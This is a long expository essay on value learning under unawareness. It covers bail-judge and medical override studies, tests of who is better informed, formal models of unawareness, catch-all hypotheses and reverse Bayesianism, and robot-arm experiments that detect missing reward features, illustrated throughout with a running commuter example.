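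The case reports show some of what misled the weaker judges. They were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, neither of which is a strong predictor of misconduct. After news that police had arrested another defendant for a serious violent crime while he was awaiting trial, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

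This would be hard for a value learner to use. The better judges and the others both considered something missing from the algorithm, and they overrode it equally often. The only background characteristic that clearly separated the two groups was a career in law enforcement, which was less common among the better judges.

The division between the groups is also imprecise, because a judge counted as better if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some judges in the better group may therefore not have beaten it. The better judges also attached conditions to release more often, such as drug treatment or supervision. If those conditions work, part of the judges' advantage comes from helping the people they released rather than from predicting who was safe to release.

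The judges had little chance to notice a decisive fact that the model lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was a video call of less than five minutes. Most of their extra information was on the same sheet as the recommendation. The commuter knows far more about her own Tuesdays than these judges knew about a defendant, so 10% would probably be much too low a base rate for a learner to use for her.

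The number of overrides is also a poor measure of how often judges have reasons to disagree, because recommendations can change their decisions without giving them new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge may then follow advice she has grounds to reject, perhaps because doing so is easier to defend, and a count of overrides would miss her reason.

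### Doctors and their relatives

Medicine offers more opportunities to see something that a model lacks, since a doctor can examine the patient. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) observe that radiologists have useful context that the AI's predictions do not take into account. Angelova and colleagues, who review this research, report that in the experiment, showing radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average unless they also received the context.

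The same review describes two studies of doctors who depart from written guidelines. Like a model, a guideline gives the same advice for every patient with the same recorded features. In a 2021 study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, Jason Abaluck and his co-authors found that measurable differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most departures, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

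Amy Finkelstein and her co-authors reported in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that these patients know more. If patients failed to follow guidelines mainly because they knew too little, the best-informed patients should follow them most.

The two findings are compatible. The first concerns doctors deciding for other people, with their decisions judged by medical benefit. By that standard, a doctor would be wrong to depart from the guideline because her patient hates the side effects of the recommended treatment. The second concerns doctors' families, who decide about their own bodies and can give side effects whatever weight they like. But it shows only that they depart from guidelines more often, which could also be due to overconfidence.

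### Whose goal the score measures

Outside observers have a better claim to know the right goal in bail decisions than in any other setting, because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct and the court explicitly tells them so. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing some other goal.

| Possible goal | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
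| Preventing the most harmful misconduct | Weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society | 91% of judges do worse than the algorithm |
| Treating racial groups equally | Compare release rates for white and non-white defendants who pose the same risk | About a third of judges have smaller gaps than the algorithm; accurate judges tend to be fairer |
| Favouring certain groups of defendants | Repeat the comparison within groups by race, age, education and seriousness of charge | At least 74% of judges do worse in every group |

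These checks make several explanations unlikely, but they can only cover goals that leave a trace in the records. The researchers mention that a judge might improperly consider a defendant's family situation, but they did not include it among the groups they compared, so compassion for a defendant's children could still count as a mistake. Angelova and colleagues accept the general point. If judges have goals the law does not permit, we can still say that they fall short of their legal duty, but we cannot attribute this to poor prediction.

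This hardly matters for a court, because the judge should not be pursuing those goals anyway. The same is true of the hiring managers, who were choosing workers for a firm. The judge and the managers act for somebody else, who is entitled to treat their private aims as bias. The commuter acts for herself, so nobody else is entitled to treat her aims that way.

A learner that takes its base rate from these studies therefore also adopts their standard of success. The low figures show that professionals who think they can out-predict an algorithm are usually wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often a person has a goal that the algorithm leaves out, because the studies either rule out such goals in advance or count them as mistakes.

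### When nobody sees the other outcome

Even if everyone agrees on the goal, an observer may be unable to tell who knew more. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a decision-maker and an adviser who face a long series of choices. One of them knows everything the other knows and more. The observer sees what each of them chooses, but sees only the outcome of the decision-maker's choice.

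Suppose first that an official and her adviser both honestly pick whichever option they expect to be better. In Babichenko's example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 3 or 1, so the risk is worth taking if the chance of success is above 50%. The same reasoning applies if the official decides on 30 risky projects. The table shows two scenarios that would produce the same record.

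| | Both reject | Official rejects, adviser would accept | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| What the observer sees | The safe payment | The safe payment | 8 successes, 2 failures |
| True chance of success if the adviser knows more | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| True chance of success if the official knows more | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The official was wrong to reject ten projects in the first world and right to reject them in the second. The two worlds differ only in how those projects would have turned out. Since nobody carried them out, no amount of further data of this kind would show which world the observer is in.

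Babichenko then supposes that the two care about nothing except winning the observer's test. He concentrates on tests that give every round a number, based on the two choices and the visible outcome, and then pick a winner from the average. If both sides choose at the same moment, such a test can identify the better-informed one. With two options, it works as follows:

1. If the two make the same choice, the outcome's value is added to the decision-maker's score.
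2. If they choose differently, the same value is subtracted.
3. The decision-maker wins if her average score in the long run is zero or more.

She therefore tries to match the adviser's choice, while he tries to avoid hers. To stay at zero, she has to mix the options in exactly the right proportions, which depend on how good each option is. If the adviser knows more than she does about how good they are, she will sometimes get the proportions wrong, and he can exploit that.

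The test leads her to make bad decisions. Suppose both know that one option is worth 9 and the other is worth 1. If she took the better option more than one time in ten, he could always recommend the other and push her score below zero. So she takes it one time in ten and averages 1.8 a round instead of 9. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the value of good decisions, and she could guarantee half by tossing a coin.

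People who overrule a model usually see its recommendation first. Babichenko shows that, in that case, no test based on average scores can determine in general whether they know something the model does not. Such a test does work when the choice is between one safe option and one risky one and the adviser, here the model, goes first. The test ignores rounds in which the decision-maker chooses the safe option. When she takes the risk, it compares the adviser's recommendation with the outcome. A decision-maker who knows more can win by taking the risk exactly when the adviser is wrong.

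If a bail algorithm recommends releasing someone the judge knows is dangerous, she can prove it wrong only by releasing him. If she detains him, which is the safe and correct decision, there will be no evidence that she was right.

Babichenko's theorems assume that everyone agrees on the value of each outcome and that one side knows everything the other does. A person and a value learner may meet neither condition. For example, a planner could know about a traffic jam that a commuter hasn't heard of, while the commuter knows that her friend is at home. Even if they shared all their information, she would value the drive differently from the planner.

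His most practical suggestion is to have both sides also forecast the outcome of the option that the decision-maker takes. The observer can then compare the forecasts with what happens, and the better-informed side will have the smaller average squared error, even though the other option's outcome remains unseen. On a Tuesday, the commuter and the planner would both forecast a 15-minute drive, so a mistake about travel time would not explain her detour.

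## How probability theory handles possibilities nobody has listed

The commuter and the planner may both estimate that the drive takes 15 minutes, but if the planner's model doesn't include friends, the planner cannot assign even a small probability to visiting one.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) takes an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who was planning a house and did not foresee that city regulations would forbid the driveway he wanted. He didn't know about the rule, and he didn't know that he didn't know, whereas someone who had merely not checked the regulations could have said so.

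Asking people about a possibility also shows the difference between thinking it unlikely and never having thought of it. Someone who thinks a rule against driveways is unlikely can answer "one in a thousand" and carry on as before. If she has never thought of such a rule, she has no answer ready, and the question makes her aware of the possibility.

### Why a single set of states is not enough

Economists usually describe knowledge with a set of states, Ω, each of which is one way the world might be. An event E is the set of states in which some statement is true. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows E, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of it. Writing ¬ before a set means all the states outside that set. Dekel and colleagues place three conditions on unawareness.

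| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she doesn't know it |
| KU introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of E in particular |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it |

Most models of knowledge also assume necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that people know whatever is true in every state. These assumptions contradict each other as soon as anyone is unaware of anything:

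1. Suppose Hart is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of being unaware of them.
2. Plausibility applies to this second unawareness too. So he does not know that he doesn't know he is unaware of the regulations.
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which he knows he is unaware of the regulations. The statement "Hart does not know he is unaware of the regulations" is therefore true in every state.
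4. By necessitation, he knows that statement. But step 2 implies that he doesn't.

Another common assumption, monotonicity, is that people know everything that follows from what they know. If a model assumes this instead of necessitation, a person who is unaware of anything knows nothing. If a model drops both assumptions, a person can be unaware of some things and know others, as Dekel and colleagues show with a three-state example. However, the example violates a much weaker rule, that someone who is aware of a statement knows that it implies itself. Under that rule and the three conditions, a person who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything.

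Some economists hoped to model unawareness as a failure to draw conclusions. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt, a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at dogs. One night both are silent. Sherlock Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson draws no conclusion and still considers every possibility open. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But in the formal model he is aware that he is unaware of it, which would mean he could name the thing he had failed to think of.

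Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to these models' use of the same states as both the analyst's and the person's descriptions of how the world might be. Each of the analyst's states specifies whether the regulations forbid the driveway, but Hart's states shouldn't mention the regulations. Philosophers have since disputed how widely the result applies, and some identify kinds of awareness that a single set of states can describe.

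The result means that a value learner's designer can't represent the planner's unawareness of the friend by adding states in which the friend is at home, because a planner that reasons with those states is aware of her.

### Several sets of states

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) avoids the contradiction by using several sets of states, ordered by how much each can express. For the commuter, a poor set might describe only routes and minutes, while a richer one also describes whether her friend is at home. Leaving the friend out of a rich state gives its counterpart in the poor set. On a Tuesday the true state belongs to the rich set, but the planner considers only states in the poor one, where "her friend is at home" is neither true nor false.

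The proof now fails at its last step. "The planner does not know it is unaware of the friend" is still true in every state that can express it, but the poor states cannot, so it is not true in every state and necessitation no longer requires the planner to know it. People in the model can also have different vocabularies, so the commuter can reason about what the planner leaves out.

But whoever writes down the rich set must already have heard of the friend, so the model helps an outsider describe the planner's blind spot without helping the planner find it. The planner can at most suspect that something is missing. Dekel and colleagues find such a suspicion quite plausible, since their conditions only stop a person from knowing exactly what she is unaware of.

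### Adding "something else" to the list

Probability theory can express the suspicion that the truth is not on the list by including that possibility as a hypothesis, called the catch-all. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) credit the philosopher Abner Shimony with discussing the idea in a 1970 essay, as a way for scientists to keep an open mind. Shimony wanted every serious proposal to have a fair chance. His rule, which he explains in *Vindication*, was that such a proposal should start with a probability high enough that an investigation could end in its acceptance.

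Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and nobody can state that probability for the catch-all. Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints an argument on this point between the statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage, first published in 1962. Savage maintained that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true.

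Savage had already accepted that such probabilities are vague. He thought the method workable as long as a person could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for its melting point assumes that it has one, but it might turn straight from solid to gas or soften gradually like glass. A chemist can still calculate the probability of each melting point, given that there is one.

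Barnard objected that such conditional answers are hard to compare. Suppose a statistician finds a probability of one third that a penny is fair, and later finds the same for another penny using a different list of alternatives. Barnard saw no reason to act the same way in both cases. Similarly, a learner that assigns a 90% probability to the commuter being careless may have considered three other explanations or thirty. And a planner that represents only travel time cannot assume in good faith that other reasons are unlikely.

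### Scoring the catch-all on the commuter's trips

To test "something else" against the commuter's 50 trips, the learner has to choose a probability for the record under that hypothesis. If it knows nothing about the unlisted reason, it has no grounds to expect one sequence of routes more than another. Giving all 2⁵⁰ possible sequences the same probability amounts to treating each trip as a fair coin toss.

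The table compares this version of the catch-all with two other explanations. Each explanation's log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual record, so a number closer to zero means a better prediction.

| Explanation | Chance of the longer route | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| She visits a friend on Tuesdays (not on the learner's list) | 90% on Tuesdays, 2.5% on other days | −7.93 |
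| She is noisy, with the best-fitting β | 20% every day | −25.02 |
| Something else | 50% every day | −34.66 |

The data favor noise over the catch-all by about 15,000 to 1 (a factor of exp(9.64)), even though the catch-all is true. If the learner started with 50% on each, it would end with less than 0.01% on the catch-all, and each further week of the same pattern would divide the catch-all's odds by about 2.6. To be undecided after ten weeks, the learner would have to start more than 99.99% certain that the right explanation was missing from its list.

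The comparison is slightly biased towards noise because it uses the β that fits best in hindsight. If the learner spreads its belief evenly over every share of longer trips from none to half, the comparison still favours noise by about 4,300 to 1.

Other versions of the catch-all also fail. One that learned how often she takes the longer route, but ignored the day, would make the same predictions as noise, so no record could distinguish the two. The learner could instead wait until it had seen the trips and then claim that "something else" had made exactly those trips certain. The log-likelihood would be zero, and the catch-all would beat even the true explanation by about 2,800 to 1. But it would beat any explanation of any record this way, like the separate excuse for every morning. To win without seeing the trips first, the catch-all would have to predict more detours on Tuesdays than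 on Wednesdays, and a learner that could make that prediction would already have much of the missing explanation.

Reserving probability for the unknown is therefore not enough. As trips accumulate, the reserved probability shifts to whichever listed hypothesis makes the best definite predictions, even if that hypothesis is false.

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid a single arbitrary number by defining the catch-all as the set of all probability functions that the listed hypotheses leave out. For the commuter, that set includes functions that make her record almost certain and functions that make it almost impossible. This describes what the learner knows more accurately, but it leaves the probability of the catch-all almost completely open. The learner can still say how many times more probable one listed explanation is than another, but not how probable either is overall.

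### When someone names the missing possibility

In the 1962 discussion, Dennis Lindley said that if somebody proposed a brilliant new hypothesis, statisticians would simply bring it in. Maurice Bartlett replied that its probability would then be zero one day and positive the next. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Philosophers and economists call this kind of change awareness growth, and have looked for a separate rule for it.

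One proposal is to take the probability for a new hypothesis from the catch-all, which the philosopher John Earman described as a "well" of probability. The catch-all then has less probability and a narrower meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Before the discovery, the catch-all was that some unknown disease causes a patient's symptoms, and afterwards it covers only the diseases that remain unknown.

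According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Earman doubted the proposal, partly because later theories would get less and less probability. If 20% is reserved for unlisted theories and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 10% and the fifth gets 0.6%. He also thought the proposal described scientific revolutions poorly, since they introduce radically new theories.

The learner also has to decide what to do with evidence it has already used. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes from a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one. She then wonders for the first time whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever the kitchen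 was like. She orders no more food, because the five results already support the new idea.

In the commuter example, the result depends heavily on this step. Suppose the learner starts with 80% on noise and 20% on the coin-toss catch-all. After ten weeks, the catch-all has fallen to about one in 61,000. The commuter then mentions her Tuesday visits, and an engineer adds them to the model. If the learner gives the visits half of what remains in the catch-all and does not reuse the old trips, it will need about seven more weeks before the visits are as probable as noise. If it instead goes back to its starting probabilities, gives the visits half of the original 20% and scores all the explanations on the same 50 trips, the visits are immediately favored by more than three million to one.

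A learner that adds new hypotheses as it learns can lose the usual Bayesian guarantee of eventually settling on the true one, even if it handles its probabilities carefully. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal does not preserve this guarantee, and offers a revised method that keeps a version of it.

### Reverse Bayesianism and its critics

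A new possibility has to take probability from the old ones or from the catch-all. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities when this happens. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state the rule as follows, where P is the person's probability before her awareness grows and P⁺ is her probability afterwards:

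P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

A and B are any two simple propositions that cannot both be true and that she had already considered and given a nonzero probability. The rule does not apply to a proposition and its negation. Their probabilities must add up to one, so preserving their ratio would fix both and leave no room for anything new.

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the rule with someone going to a cinema without knowing which film is on. She thinks it will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Her awareness can grow by refinement, when she realises that the language might be easy or difficult and divides each old possibility in two. It can also grow by expansion, when she realises that the film might be a drama. If she thought German twice as likely as French before, the rule requires her to think so after either change. This seems sensible because neither realisation appears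 to affect which language the film is in.

The rule does not fix how much probability a new possibility should get. Suppose a learner assigns 60% to the commuter making slips, 30% to her liking long drives and 10% to her thinking the longer route is quicker. When it learns about the friend, it could assign 10% or 90% to the commuter visiting her friend. The rule requires only that the other three probabilities stay in the proportions 6:3:1. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. These people have a belief about how likely a discovery is and assign a utility to consequences that nobody can describe and that may not exist.

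Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, and offer informal counterexamples. The commuter's record can provide one. Before the learner has heard of the friend, it compares two hypotheses, that the commuter is careful and that she is careless. A careful commuter would take a route that is five minutes slower on 2.5% of trips, and a careless one would do so on 20%. If the learner starts with equal odds, the commuter's record, which includes ten longer trips, favours "careless" by about 390,000 to 1.

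Then the learner finds out about the visits, which account for the Tuesdays. Only the other 40 trips still bear on how careful she is, and she took the longer route on one of them. Those trips favour "careful" by about 280 to 1. But reverse Bayesianism would have the learner go on believing that she is careless, because "careful" and "careless" were both on the old list and can't both be true.

The rule holds if the old hypotheses are read as "careful, with nothing but time to consider" and "careless, with nothing but time to consider". The ratio between those two stays at 390,000 to 1, and "careful, with a friend to visit" is a new hypothesis. But on that reading the rule doesn't cover whether the commuter is careful, which is what the planner has to estimate. Applying the rule to the equal odds at the start and scoring the whole record again gives the right answer, but it requires the learner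 to separate its starting assumptions from everything it has concluded since.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can draw this line in general. In their view, growing awareness replaces the whole space of possibilities, and even familiar propositions are understood differently because they relate to others in new ways. For example, the learner took "She took the longer route" as evidence of carelessness before knowing about the friend. If so, there is no clear set of old beliefs that a rule could leave unchanged. They accept that the rule is compelling under its advocates' restrictions.

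The philosopher Anna Mahtani published further counterexamples in 2021. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) responds by dividing awareness growth into two stages. A person first revises her picture of what is possible, then extends her beliefs to cover it. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases belong to the first stage, which needs its own theory before anyone can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

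### Searching for new actions

All these rules apply after someone has thought of the new possibility. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) examines when an agent can use search to find what it is missing. The paper starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning, but its agent doesn't know all the actions it can take. For example, someone new to a video game may use only the arrow keys because it hasn't occurred to her that the game also responds to her eye movements.

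The agent knows that it may be missing something, so it has an extra action, "explore", which uses a turn and sometimes reveals a new action. Let D(1, t) be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and every earlier attempt has failed. This chance can rise with time, as when someone presses every part of a new phone in search of the power button. It can stay constant if each attempt is a random test. It can fall, as when a mathematician who has searched for years begins to doubt that a proof exists.

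Whether the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …, continued for ever:

- If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour whenever a missing action might be better than everything the agent already knows. (If there is only one state, the condition uses the actual number of missing actions.)
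- If the sum is infinite, an algorithm can guarantee it with any probability short of certainty.

The chance of discovery may therefore shrink, but not so fast that the agent could search forever and still miss the action. The table compares two rates of decline. Halpern and colleagues use the faster one in an example.

| Attempts so far | Chance of having found nothing if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)² | Chance of having found nothing if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) |
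|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

At the faster rate, the chance of failure never drops below one half. If the known action gives a reward of 1 per turn and the hidden one gives 3, the agent can expect to average at most 2 per turn, however long it plays. It may be no better off even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action gives. As Halpern and colleagues observe, a mathematician can know that a proof of a famous conjecture would be valuable without having any idea what the proof is.

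Even when the sum is infinite, the wait can be very long. If the sum grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required, which computer scientists generally consider manageable. If it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of that logarithm, the time is exponential. In the easy case of a constant 1% chance, the algorithm would explore a single state 439 times to keep the overall risk of failure below 5%.

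The theorem covers missing actions, which are an easier problem than the value learner's because an agent that discovers an action can try it and observe the reward. A planner that discovered the friend's street could drive along it every day and still record only 15 minutes, because it can't observe what the visit is worth to the commuter. The agent also needs to know the discovery probabilities in advance, and a designer would have trouble estimating how likely a value learner is to discover a reason that nobody has thought of.

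Asking the commuter a question is a closer equivalent of exploring. If the planner asks only whether she wanted a quicker, cheaper or smoother drive, the chance of hearing about her friend is zero each time, and so is the sum of those chances, however often it asks. If she can instead answer in her own words, and has a constant 1% chance of mentioning her friend each time, she is more likely than not to have done so after 69 questions. The planner will still learn nothing unless it can turn her answer into a new term in its model.

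## Detecting that something is missing

A planner would ask the commuter an open question only if it had some sign that its model leaves something out. Bobu and colleagues propose a sign that a robot can calculate from a person's behaviour. The robot estimates the rationality parameter β along with the reward weights, instead of fixing β in advance. If β is low for all reward weights, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the behaviour well, and the robot treats this as evidence that its model is missing something.

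### Low β as a warning

The robot starts with a probability for every combination of weights θ and rationality β. It updates them all each time the person demonstrates a task or corrects the robot's movement:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Here u is what the person did, b is the probability of a combination of θ and β beforehand, and b′ is its probability afterwards. P(u | θ, β) comes from the Boltzmann model, and ∝ means the robot rescales the results so they add up to one. The robot raises a flag if, for every possible θ, the most probable β is below a chosen threshold.

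As the commuter's routes showed, β and the weights affect choices only as a product. The researchers therefore scale every list of weights to length one, so that θ describes only how the features trade off and β carries their overall strength. The size of β still depends on the task, and they suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations. The time-only learner's estimate for the commuter is 0.277 per minute, but we can't tell from her record whether that is low for her.

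When someone pushes a moving robot arm, the robot has to react at once, and the full update is too slow. Bobu and colleagues replace it with a comparison between the actual push and the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

- β̂ is the estimate of β.
- u is the person's push, measured as a torque at each joint, and ‖u‖² is its squared size.
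- u\* is the gentlest push with the same effect on the known features.
- k is the number of dimensions of a push, one for each joint.
- λ is how strongly the model assumes that people dislike effort.

The formula follows from the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of a push roughly proportional to β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)). The logarithm of this is (k/2) ln β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²), which peaks where k/(2β) equals λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²). Solving for β gives the estimator.

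In an invented example, a push can go only down or sideways, so k is 2, and λ is 1. The robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, which a sideways push does not affect. If the owner pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 0.5 sideways, β̂ is 2/(2 × 0.25), or 4. If she pushes with 3 downwards and 4 sideways, β̂ is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. With the second push, she may have been clumsy, or she may have been steering the cup away from something the robot cannot represent.

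### Experiments with a robot arm

For the demonstrations, 12 people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The model allowed 19 possible sets of weights and nine possible values of β, from 0.01 to 100. The researchers told the participants what to aim for in each of four cases.

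| Aim | Known to the robot? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights and a high β |
| Keep the cup away from one's own body | No | β was low under every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | The robot read some demonstrations, with high β, as avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Single demonstrations were unclear, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

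The method worked as intended in the first two cases. In the third, because of the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it well away from the laptop. Given one of these paths, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. It did not flag a missing feature, because a feature it already had explained the path very well. If someone later put the laptop away, a robot that had learned this would have no reason to keep hot coffee away from its owner.

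Other people in the third case took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. When the researchers combined all 12, the overall β was also low, although the laptop explanation remained slightly ahead. The combined demonstrations therefore misled the robot less than some people's did on their own, but only because people chose different paths. If the furniture had forced every path away from both the body and the laptop, more demonstrations would only have made the robot more confident in the wrong explanation. The same problem occurs with the commuter whose friend stays home when it rains. The commuter's choices give a β of 0.733 and wrongly suggest a preference for driving in the rain.

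The fourth case shows the opposite error. By the robot's measure, the best path brings the cup down to the table immediately and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually because that seemed more natural to them, and the robot rated this as poor execution even though it had the right feature.

For the corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm once during a task to adjust the cup's distance from the table, its distance from a person or its angle. The researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about different subsets of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the subset included the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

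Pushes to correct an unknown feature gave values of β̂ close to zero, while pushes to correct a known one gave a wide range of values, depending on how well people pushed. The robot interprets a new push by comparing the push's β̂ with both sets of earlier results. It can do this only because the researchers had told people what to correct and so could label each push. A robot in someone's home would have to rely on labels from the laboratory, where the designers already knew what was missing.

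In a user study, 12 more people corrected the robot while it updated its weights. Sometimes it carried the cup too high, and sometimes it held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for and compared a robot that estimated β with one that used a fixed value. Estimating β lowered regret when the correction concerned a feature outside the robot's model (p = 0.001), but the two robots did about equally well when the feature was inside the model (p = 0.9991).

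With a fixed β, pushes to straighten the cup changed how high the robot carried it, because each push also moved the cup up or down a little. Estimating β helped because the robot then largely disregarded these pushes. Participants reported less unwanted learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding them, which is reasonable because the robot still could not represent the cup's angle.

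This early work dealt with simple movements and a handful of features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes two lines of research that developed from it or alongside it. Some researchers, including Zurek and co-authors (2021), continued to look for behaviour that a robot's hypotheses cannot explain. Others, including Lourenço and co-authors (2023), tried to work out which features a person's teaching had covered well and which badly.

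### A gap or a clumsy person?

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the robot's features from an error in the Boltzmann model of how people choose. It also can't distinguish such a gap from ordinary carelessness. A commuter with no friend on either route and a true β of 0.277 per minute would also take the longer route on 20% of mornings. The time-only learner would calculate the same β for both commuters, even with a longer record.

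A richer set of hypotheses can make the problem worse, because it is more likely to include one that fits a single demonstration by accident. The researchers address this by collecting many demonstrations in varied situations, since a wrong explanation that fits one of them is unlikely to fit them all.

The two commuters differ in when they take the longer route. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of a slip depends only on the options' values, so it is the same every morning if those values don't change. The careless commuter's detours should therefore be spread across the week, while the other commuter's fall mostly on Tuesdays.

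Suppose the trip log records the weekday, but the learner's model has no term for it. The learner can then check its residuals, the differences between what she did and what the model predicted. In the table, a longer trip is 1 and a direct trip is 0.

| | Mornings | Longer trips predicted | Longer trips taken | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesdays | 10 | 2 | 9 | +0.70 |
| Other weekdays | 40 | 8 | 1 | −0.175 |
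| All days | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The residuals cancel out over the whole record, so their total doesn't show that anything is missing. A likelihood-ratio test compares the time-only model with one that allows a different rate on Tuesdays. The test statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods, 2 × (25.02 − 7.93), or 34.2. The second model has one extra parameter, so the test has one degree of freedom. If the weekday made no difference, chance would produce a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one as high as 34.2 about once in 200 million tests.

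Those probabilities are approximations for large samples, and ten Tuesdays is a small sample, but we can get an exact figure by counting. There are about 10.3 billion ways to place ten longer trips among 50 mornings. Only 401 of them put nine or ten of the trips on Tuesdays, a proportion of about one in 26 million.

The learner would not know in advance to look at Tuesdays. If it tested 1,000 irrelevant variables at the usual 5% level, about 50 would appear to matter by chance. A common precaution is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so here a pattern would count only if it had less than a one in 20,000 probability of arising by chance. The Tuesday pattern passes easily, but visits she made to a friend twice a year would not.

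Even a very strong result rules out only the evenly scattered slips that the Boltzmann model assumes. Residuals can't show whether the detours reflect a missing consideration or a mistake the commuter makes at regular times. She might work late on Mondays and be so tired on Tuesdays that she misses her turn. The statistic would still be 34.2, although she would have no reason for the longer trip and might welcome a reminder.

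### What the order of the trips reveals

If the log has no dates but keeps the trips in order, the learner can search for a cycle. Checking every cycle length from two trips to ten, from every possible starting position, takes 54 comparisons. One of these, every fifth trip starting with the second, picks out exactly the Tuesdays. Even allowing for all 54 comparisons, the probability of a match this good by chance is no more than about two in a million.

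This works because she drives every working day. If she took a Wednesday off, every later Tuesday would move up one place in the order and the cycle would break. A friend with irregular shifts would leave no cycle, although a long stretch at home would still bunch the visits together.

With only weekly totals, most of the evidence disappears. If her two slips happened in different weeks, eight weeks had one longer trip, one had two and one had none. A careless driver who took ten longer trips would spread them at least this evenly 3.5% of the time. That is slightly suspicious but could easily be luck.

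If even the weekly totals are missing from the log, the only data left is the overall count of ten longer trips out of 50. The time-only model makes ten the most likely total when β is 0.277, so no test of that total can provide evidence against the model.

Repeated choices can reveal a hidden reason even without dates. Suppose the planner asks the commuter twice each morning which route she would prefer, and each answer is as reliable as her driving. A careless commuter who picks the longer route at random 20% of the time would give matching answers on 68% of mornings. The commuter with a friend would give matching answers on 82% of Tuesdays and 95% of other days, or about 92% of days overall. Her answers change between days but seldom within a morning, which suggests that something about the day matters to her.

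The planner has to keep track of which answers came from the same morning, and she has to think about the question afresh each time, because a careless person who remembered her first answer and repeated it would look just as consistent.

### Completeness

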